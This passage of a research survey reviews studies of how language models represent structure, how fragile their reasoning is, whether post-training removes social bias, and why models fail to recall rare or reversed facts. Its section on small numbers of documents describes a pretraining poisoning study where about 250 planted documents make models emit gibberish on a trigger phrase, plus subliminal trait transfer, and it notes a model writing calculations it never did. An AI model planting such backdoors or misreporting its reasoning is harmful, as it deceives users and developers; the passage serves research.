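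|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

With less tidy role vectors, each word spreads across the whole grid, but a simple calculation can still recover which word is the subject. The full equation is

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f stands for a filler, r for its role, and W and b turn the grid into a vector of the right length.

Nobody designed language models to use this equation. To test whether they had learned to use something like it, McCoy and colleagues chose a set of roles and fitted the equation to a network's vectors. They then replaced those vectors with the equation's output and ran the rest of the network. If the network still answers correctly, the equation has captured the information the later computation requires.

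Their main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to work out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, draw conclusions from syllogisms, predict the output of short Python programs, and rewrite sentences, for instance in the passive. In every layer, the researchers replaced the model's vectors for the parts of the question that varied. With roles suited to each task, average accuracy always stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

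They also edited single parts of the representation. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they removed "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then usually behaved as if the economists were polite. Averaged across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time.

A flexible enough equation might just store every pairing of word and role separately. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings when fitting the equation, then tested it on those pairings. It performed well above their baseline on every task except arithmetic.

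They argue that networks implement symbols only approximately. In another experiment, a separate decoder learned to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that GPT-OSS produced for the final full stop. It got 71% of sentences exactly right from the model's own vectors and 96% from the equation's versions of them. The decoder had learned to use the structure and did better when the equation supplied it without noise.

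These findings count against the idea that networks handle only loose associations between words. They are weaker evidence that a model applies rules. Any model that can turn an active sentence into a passive one has to keep track of who did what, whether or not it applies rules. If an edit changes the 3 in a sum to an 8, a bag of heuristics that responds to the number in that position would also give the correct new answer. McCoy and colleagues say they describe the form of the vectors, not how the network produces or processes them. They also had to propose the roles themselves, and tested only narrow tasks.

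In earlier studies, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object, which is the kind of failure the systematicity argument predicts. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop the structure only for combinations that appear in its training data. If so, a model could have well-organised representations and still fail where its training data are sparse.

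### Where a reworded problem goes wrong

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked for where in a model a change of wording leads to a different answer. They rewrote 677 school math problems from GSM8K by changing either the names or the number format, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but failed the rewritten version.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
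|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Layers in the model | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| First layer to diverge, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| First layer to diverge, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Flips repaired by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The flip rates leave out problems that went from wrong to right, so a model can flip on some problems without becoming less accurate overall. If a model had the same accuracy p on both versions and its two answers were independent, it would flip on p(1 − p) of the problems, which is at most 25%. The rates for new names are close to that or below it, so they don't show that new names lower accuracy. They may only show that any small change can turn an uncertain answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.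 The rates for number formats are far above 25%, so the new formats almost certainly lowered accuracy.

Han and colleagues used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the two versions led to different predictions. On average, this happened about two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in other pairs. This difference is a weak predictor of flips. Given one flipped pair and one other pair, picking the one that diverged earlier would identify the flipped pair only 54% to 61% of the time.

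The models differed much more in how their errors spread. In Llama-3, copying activations from the original problem into a single layer often restored the right answer, but in the other two models it almost never did, which suggests the effect of the rewording was spread over many layers. Even in Llama-3, the best attempt at a lasting repair fixed only 12.2% of the flipped answers. Han and colleagues looked inside the models only at the point where the models give the answer, so the researchers may have missed mistakes earlier in the written working.

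### Is the chain of thought a mirage?

A chain of thought is easier to study than activations because anyone can read it, but it may not describe what the model did. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation they found no trace of.

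Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, went further, arguing that the apparent reasoning comes from patterns in the training data. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The strings are changed by two operations: rot-13, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and moving the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

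The models solved every problem when the combination of operations had appeared in training. They solved 0.01% of problems that combined familiar operations in a new way, and none that included an unfamiliar operation. After training on four-letter strings, they also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters, leaving four in the output.

The models sometimes wrote correct steps but a wrong answer, or the reverse. On one new combination, the intermediate string was always right and the answer almost always wrong. In another test, models trained to do the two operations in only one order had to do them in the other. They evidently kept to the order they were trained on, so the intermediate string was always wrong. The answer was still always right, because the two operations give the same result in either order (APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways).

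Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. If the loss on any problem lies between 0 and B, then with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a small term

where Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The theorem says that a model should do well on problems like those it trained on. It doesn't say that the model must fail on others. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the right-hand side is at least B, which is true of any model, however good.

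Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models, with up to 3 billion weights, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B after training them on the letter puzzles. But the puzzles are much less varied than web text, so the finding may not apply to models trained on much of the web. Training on only three combinations of two operations does little to make a model learn how to combine operations in general, however many weights it has.

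The method of training may matter too. Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve longer chains when training on worked examples does not. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, models quickly learned a new combination when it made up 0.015% of the examples in further training. This result fits the view that the training data determine what a model can do, but it also suggests that the models already had most of the skill and that a little more training can close such gaps.

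### Putting mistakes into the reasoning

If a model's answer depends on its written steps, a mistake in those steps should harm the answer unless the model detects it. Two studies from early 2026 tested this and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. When they changed the result of one calculation, Ministral 3B lost 58 percentage points of accuracy and Gemma 3 4B lost 56. In one problem, someone has 42 + 14 buttons and gives away half. The altered solution gave the total as 54, and GPT-4o mini halved that to get 27 instead of 28. Given a similar mistake in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and corrected it.

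The researchers also changed units, for example from 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds. This lowered scores by an average of 9 points, and GPT-5.2's score by 8. But some questions didn't specify a unit, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct in a different unit.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open reasoning models in the middle of their own reasoning. They inserted wrong steps, false facts, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and then let each model continue. Nearly all the models recovered in most cases, though the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, did worst. Interruptions near the start did more damage than later ones.

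Recovery often began with a word such as "Wait". Sentences expressing doubt became more common right after an interruption and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the paraphrase kept the content but lost most of the doubt. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident style, usually produced much shorter chains, and made more mistakes than after any other change. So the style of the text affected the answer even when its content was correct.

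The two studies mostly agree where they test similar models. The large losses in *Fragile Thoughts* come from small conventional models. After an arithmetic mistake, GPT-5.2 lost 7 points, Qwen3-235B lost 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none. With 100 problems per test, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Differences in set-up explain some of the remaining difference. Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied someone else's solution, and a model asked to complete it may take the existing steps as given. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model could already solve. They also counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of eight continuations were right, so a model that recovered on 90% of attempts at every problem would score 99.5%.

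Success may depend less on which model began the reasoning than on which model continues it. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% of problems when it took over a disturbed chain of reasoning from the smallest model, while the smallest model succeeded on 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B.

A model's written reasoning seems to influence its answer without fully determining it, so a chain of thought is not a complete record of the computation. A right answer after a disturbance could also mean that the model ignores its written reasoning altogether, but this is unlikely as a general explanation because the models often commented on the inserted text before correcting it, and a paraphrase alone changed their results.

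### Can shortcuts and structure coexist?

The two accounts are compatible. A model can store a problem in an orderly way, with each number or word tied to its role, and then use a collection of shortcuts to reach the answer. Arithmetic in GPT-OSS may be an example. It had the largest gap in accuracy when the equation replaced the model's vectors, and it was the only task on which the equation failed with new pairings. One would expect this if the model treated particular numbers in particular positions as separate cases, as the heuristics in Llama 3 do. But the two studies used different models and methods, so the link is a guess.

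To decide between the three views, researchers would have to study the steps of a calculation as closely as McCoy and colleagues studied the representation of the question. They could take a model that has public training data and reads numbers digit by digit, and look for a component that handles carrying when the model adds. If the model has learned the rule, altering that component should change its answers to all sums that need a carry, and only those, even when the numbers are rare in the training data.

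If each range of numbers had its own neurons, and further training only added more of them, that would support the critics. If reinforcement learning replaced the separate neurons with a shared component, that would be strong evidence that training can turn shortcuts into rules. And if the shared component worked only for numbers and formats that are common in the training text, the data view would explain both why the model has a rule and where the rule stops working.

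## Does later training remove the biases a model learns from its data?

Pretraining makes a model likely to repeat claims that are common in its training text, including claims about groups of people. Developers then use post-training to stop the model from repeating the worst of them, and models now mostly give polite answers to direct questions about ethnic groups or women. Some researchers take this as a sign that post-training removes bias, while others think it mainly teaches models not to state biases that still affect their decisions.

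### How bias gets in

Song and colleagues point out that bias can come from a model's architecture and from human ratings as well as from the training text. The architecture's sensitivity to order can favour some social groups, even though it has nothing to do with them in itself. If a model tends to favour the first of two applicants in a prompt and an employer lists applicants alphabetically, groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet will gain.

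Ratings affect a chatbot through a reward model, which is trained to predict them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models are about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often give them lower scores. Training a chatbot on these scores steers it away from the dialect.

Researchers first measured the effect of the text itself in word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word a single vector based on the words it appears near. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues put a typical result in the title of a paper, *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* A year later Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the Word Embedding Association Test. As *Bias in AI systems* explains, it compares two sets of words, such as male and female names, by their closeness to two sets of attributes, such as career and family words. Closeness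 here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each name,

association = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words

Suppose "Paul" has an average cosine of 0.40 with career words and 0.25 with family words, while "Lisa" has 0.28 and 0.38. Subtracting the family average from the career average gives an association of 0.15 for "Paul", who is more closely associated with careers, and −0.10 for "Lisa", who is more closely associated with family. The effect size d is the difference between the average associations of male and female names, divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all the names. A d above 0.8 is conventionally considered large. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) still found values from 1.01 to 1.45 for gender in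 recent open models.

### Evidence that post-training reduces bias

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested whether 77 models favor "us" over "them", a bias that doesn't depend on any particular group. Each model wrote 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and a classifier labeled each one positive, neutral or negative. Across the 56 models that could simply continue the opening words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In samples of the web text that developers use for pretraining, the figures were 68% and 70%. So the models had the same bias as their data, perhaps in a stronger form.

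Models post-trained on human preferences showed less of both tendencies. However, Hu and colleagues usually had to give these models a longer prompt that included some text for context. In the few models that could take both kinds of prompt, changing the prompt alone sometimes lowered the bias and sometimes raised it, so part of the apparent benefit of post-training may come from the prompt.

### The same message in two dialects

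Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, have the best evidence for the opposite position. From an existing dataset they took about 2,000 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They then asked models to complete a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be", without mentioning race. For a word such as "lazy",

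score = average over all pairs of log [P("lazy" | African American version) / P("lazy" | standard version)]

A positive score means the dialect makes the word more probable. Since the two versions have the same meaning, the difference must come from the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models linked African American English to adjectives more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. When the prompts named African Americans, the same models gave mostly positive adjectives. The researchers also tried other dialects and text with random errors, and neither explained the result.

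They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, to find out what post-training had changed. The table gives the average favourability of each model's strongest associations, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small change in the second row could be due to chance. OpenAI made other changes between these models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, but whatever improved the overt answers barely improved the covert ones. Larger models also had less overt prejudice and more covert prejudice than smaller ones. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that overt and covert prejudice differ in this way because developers and raters recognise open racism and train against it, while common sets of training examples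 contain nothing that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike.

The dialect affected decisions too. The models matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These figures come from old models, and they arguably measure an association rather than predict how a real system would behave, since nobody can decide guilt from a tweet.

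### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025, began with a model that did well on the usual tests. When a question invited a stereotype but gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. They then adapted a psychological test in which people sort words into categories. The model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. If the list mixes humanities and science subjects,

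bias = (share of "girl" labels on humanities) + (share of "boy" labels on sciences) − 1

The bias score is 1 for a perfectly stereotyped answer and 0 for one that splits the words evenly between the two labels. In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to seven subjects, five of them humanities, and "boy" to seven, five of them sciences. That answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When asked to label pleasant and unpleasant words "white" or "black", GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Eight models together showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

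This test exaggerates weak associations. A model that gives "wedding" only a slightly higher probability with Julia than with Ben may still write "Julia" every time, just as a 90% share of "she" in the training text can become 100% in the output. The test also doesn't show whether a model has merely learned that a stereotype exists. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a score of zero, because a model that had learned nothing about stereotypes couldn't recognise one.

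Bai and colleagues therefore also asked the model to make decisions. For example, it wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, and to recommend White candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones. The bias shrank when the researchers asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 said yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying humanities 100% of the time.

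When GPT-4's association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high. But the association and decision tasks were in the same prompt. A model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" may assign Julia the wedding workshop only because that continues the pattern, so this figure probably overstates the link.

The evidence up to 2024 suggests that post-training mostly changed models' statements. It also affected some decisions, since the models refused about 20% of the decision tasks.

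### Does reasoning first make a difference?

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-labelling test on 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
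| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because one model produced both scores. For GPT, Apsel and Jones had to compare two different models, and for Llama they only added an instruction to think step by step.

Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones. "Cause" often comes before "damage" or "illness", and "restore" before "peace" or "health". Models tended to pair "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any of them. So reasoning doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones think it may instead bring in values from post-training, which cover race and gender but not the word "cause". If so, the model still has its associations about race and gender but doesn't act on them when it reasons.

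That may be good enough for a user if the model recognises when a stereotype matters. The reduction was large for the familiar stereotype about careers and families, but close to zero for words about skin tone and body weight, which have many innocent uses. Apsel and Jones also cite studies in which reasoning made bias worse on some explicit tests. Reasoning therefore reduces bias only partly, and only in some models.

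### Recent audits of hiring

Economists commonly test for hiring discrimination by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this standard method to 14 models. For each of about 6,000 real job postings in the United States, they made four pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview, with reasoning switched off. The table shows the gaps in "yes" rates between the two groups, in percentage points, for some of the models.

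| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants by slightly more than the 1.6 points economists found among large American employers. Every later model either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by as much as 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the later models also favoured women, and Claude 3 Haiku did so by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

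Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the bias in the pretraining data and then became more accurate. This is plausible, because web text probably didn't come to favour Black applicants so quickly. But they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after post-training.

The design may also make the models look less biased than they are. The names come from lists in well-known studies of discrimination, a subject that has had much more publicity than dialect. The training text almost certainly discusses these studies, so the models may show less bias with these names than with others.

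An average gap also doesn't show how often the name changes the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, choosing only the White applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is the 2.12-point gap. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, and most of these cancelled out in the average. A model that chose only the White applicant in 1,000 pairs and only the Black applicant in another 1,000 would have no average racial gap, but the name would have changed its answer in one pair in twelve. Such a model would be brittle because its answers depend on an irrelevant detail, even if it isn't socially biased on average.

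Other audits found bias in a different direction from this one. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that differed in gender and ethnic group but not in work history, education or skills. In every test, the models' average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

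The male and female versions also used different descriptions, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues gave both the same description, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, so a man described as "empathetic" would probably get a lower salary too.

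A model could well invite women to interview more often and still estimate lower salaries for them, because post-training has probably covered hiring decisions more thoroughly than salary estimates. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, in which realistic details about the employer led models to favour Black and female candidates by up to 12 points, and simple instructions to be fair did not prevent it.

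The wording of a job advertisement also affects how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers* tested six open models, including DeepSeek-R1, and found that assertive language in a posting lowered the scores of female candidates, while language about cooperation partly reversed this. Coded wording that hints at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more. The effect came mainly from the explicit label the models received for each candidate's group. This fits Song and colleagues' observation that a bias developers have reduced in one context often returns in another.

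### What would an unbiased model do?

People disagree about bias partly because they have different goals. Gao and colleagues want equal treatment, so they also count a gap in favour of Black applicants as a fault. Someone who wants a model to offset discrimination elsewhere might welcome that gap. The salary estimates raise a different problem. Women earn less on average, so a lower estimate for a woman might be more accurate, but an employer who used it to set pay would perpetuate the difference.

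Even simple goals can conflict, such as hiring only qualified people and hiring the same share of each group. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 100 posts, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second are qualified. An employer who hires only the qualified applicants takes 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. To hire 50 from each, the employer would have to reject ten qualified people from the first group and accept ten unqualified people from the second. Training cannot make a model meet both goals unless the same share of each group is qualified.

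A developer also cannot aim to remove every skew. *AI biases as asymmetries* points out that language models work because they record which words tend to go together. Anyone designing a test for bias therefore has to specify which association is harmful, and in which use.

### Anchoring and framing

People also make errors of judgement that have nothing to do with groups, and models inherit many of them. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. A model deciding how much of a budget to allocate may name a higher figure if it is first asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. Another is framing, in which the wording of the options influences the choice. A model may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates are equivalent.

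Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, devised a way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. They took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on both its original set of instructions and answers and the other model's set. They repeated each fine-tuning run three times and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. If the biases come from pretraining, models with the same pretraining should have similar biases, whereas if they come from the fine-tuning data, models fine-tuned on the same data should.

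With each model's 32 scores treated as a point in space, models with the same pretraining were 11% closer together on average than models with different pretraining. Models that shared fine-tuning data were only 4% closer than models that didn't. The pattern was the same in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by people outside the study.

Fine-tuning still brought out one bias, though the pretrained model determined its direction. On a test of how far beliefs sway judgements of valid arguments, neither T5 nor OLMo had a clear bias before fine-tuning. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most versions of each model were still biased in the same direction.

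T5 and OLMo differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so "pretraining" here covers more than the text. The researchers mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, which may understate what later training can do. They also did not test reinforcement learning. Their result is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does not erase biases from pretraining, but weaker evidence about the much more extensive post-training of current models.

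### Can developers clean the data?

If a model learns its biases in pretraining, the obvious remedy is to improve the text, for example by using a program to filter out documents that insult a group. Hu and colleagues tested a version of this on a small scale. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on tweets by American partisans made its output much more hostile to "them" and fonder of "us". When the researchers deleted every positive sentence about "us" and every negative one about "them" before fine-tuning, the bias stayed near or below its original level. Deleting only half of these sentences hardly helped.

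Filters also delete text they should keep. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, common quality filters disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. If a filter deletes ordinary uses of a dialect, parodies may make up a larger share of the remaining examples. And a filter for open insults can't detect bias spread across thousands of individually harmless sentences, such as those that call nurses "she".

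Counterfactual augmentation deals with that problem by adding text. For every sentence about a nurse, a program adds a copy with the gender reversed, so "The nurse finished her shift" is joined by "The nurse finished his shift". If the original text has "she" 90 times and "he" 10 times, the enlarged text has each 100 times, and pretraining pushes the model towards an even split. The program has to leave some sentences alone, such as those about pregnancy or real people. Adding copies in another dialect would also be much harder, because the program would have to translate each sentence instead of reversing a pronoun.

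In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tried fine-tuning a model to treat paired tweets in the two dialects equally. This reduced the average bias on some traits when the model judged one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it judged both together. Bai and colleagues had also found more bias in comparisons, which matters for hiring because employers usually have to compare applicants.

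### Small numbers of documents and hidden traits

Cleaning most of the data may not be enough if a few bad documents can do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in pretraining data to make models write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using proportionally more clean text for the larger ones. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

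A possible reason lies in how pretraining works. If a phrase occurs only in the planted documents, the model learns what to write after it from those documents alone, however much other text there is. Words involved in ordinary stereotypes, such as "nurse", occur in a vast number of other documents, which dilute the effect of any 250. The experiment is therefore more a warning about rare phrases and deliberate attacks than an explanation of social bias. Anthropic, which took part in the work, says nobody knows whether the number of planted documents needed stays constant for larger models or more complex behaviour.

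A filter can also miss a bias that leaves no visible sign in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes came to prefer cats too. They call this effect subliminal learning.

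The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues argue that adjusting the student's weights to imitate the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways, but only if both models started with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method. Its argument is about open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably.

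A company that uses a biased model to generate training text, then deletes every biased sentence, could still pass some of the bias on to a new model, at least if both models have the same base. This matters even if the effect is limited, because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. Generating the text with a model that has a different base would be a simple precaution.

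### Changing the model from inside

Developers can also change the model's activations instead of its data. In activation steering, a researcher runs the model on many matched pairs of prompts, for instance in two dialects, and averages the difference between their activations. This gives a direction in the model's internal space that roughly corresponds to dialect. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model runs can change how dialect affects the answer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies the method to dialect bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues used a similar intervention to make judgements of logical validity depend less on whether the conclusion is believable.

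Steering changes a model's output without retraining, but the bias returns when the steering stops. Steering is more useful for testing whether post-training has removed a bias. A fair model should still represent a writer's dialect, because it has to understand the text, but the dialect shouldn't affect which job it recommends. Researchers could take the pretrained and post-trained versions of one open model, copy the activations that represent dialect from one prompt into a prompt with the same content in another dialect, and compare the recommendations. If this changed the pretrained version's choices but not the post-trained version's, even in kinds of decisions that post-training had not covered, the bias would be gone from those decisions.

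A second experiment could test how easily the bias comes back. Researchers would fine-tune the post-trained model on a few biased examples, and do the same with a model pretrained on balanced text. If the bias appeared much faster in the first model and spread to topics outside the examples, that would suggest post-training had only suppressed it.

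## Does an external memory cure the failures?

An external memory gives a model something to consult, such as an index of documents or a record of its own past work. Unlike later training, it doesn't change the model's weights. The case for adding a memory starts from a fault in how weights store facts.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In 30 of the facts the name always came before the description, and in another 30 it always came after. The training data included 30 paraphrases of each fact. It also included other facts in both orders, so the model had a chance to learn that such statements work both ways. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 175 billion weights.

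| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and different training settings made no difference. But when the sentence linking the name and description was in the prompt, models could produce either one from the other.

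Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. When they took the pairs it got right, gave it the parent and asked for the celebrity, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each. This exaggerates the gap, because they tested only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction. Post-training may also have taught GPT-4 not to reveal information about private people, but Llama models without post-training showed the gap too.

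The likely cause is the next-token prediction objective. Training on the sentence about Barrington makes "the director of" more probable after the name, but it doesn't require the model to produce the name from the description. Controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) support this account. The models had learned inverse relations, and the failure largely disappeared once they had seen facts in both orders.

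*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words and mostly escape the curse. On the invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of reversed questions. When the researchers never hid the names during training, so that BERT never had to predict one, its accuracy fell to 0%. The model therefore has to practise producing the name, because seeing the words on both sides of a gap is not enough. Inside the models, the representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse, and a simple classifier could not find a consistent step from one to the other. This suggests the models store the two directions as separate entries, although the classifier would have missed a more complicated link.

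Web text states many facts in both orders, but not all of them. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the reversal curse persists in models trained on trillions of words because so many facts are rare. They trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this greatly improved answers to reversed questions.

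### Facts that few documents mention

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much a fact's rarity in the pretraining data affects a model's accuracy. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000. The count is rough, because in a manual check only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

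People given the relevant text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also ran one of the most direct tests of the data view. They deleted all the matching documents for a sample of questions and trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on what remained. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents.

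They estimated from the trend that a model would need about 10¹⁸ weights to match people on rare questions. Recent models seem to do better than that trend implies. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

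The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

By these figures, the model stores most of the rare facts but has trouble recalling them. The definitions widen the gap between storage and knowledge, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A fact from a little-visited Wikipedia page is also much less rare than one that appears in ten documents.

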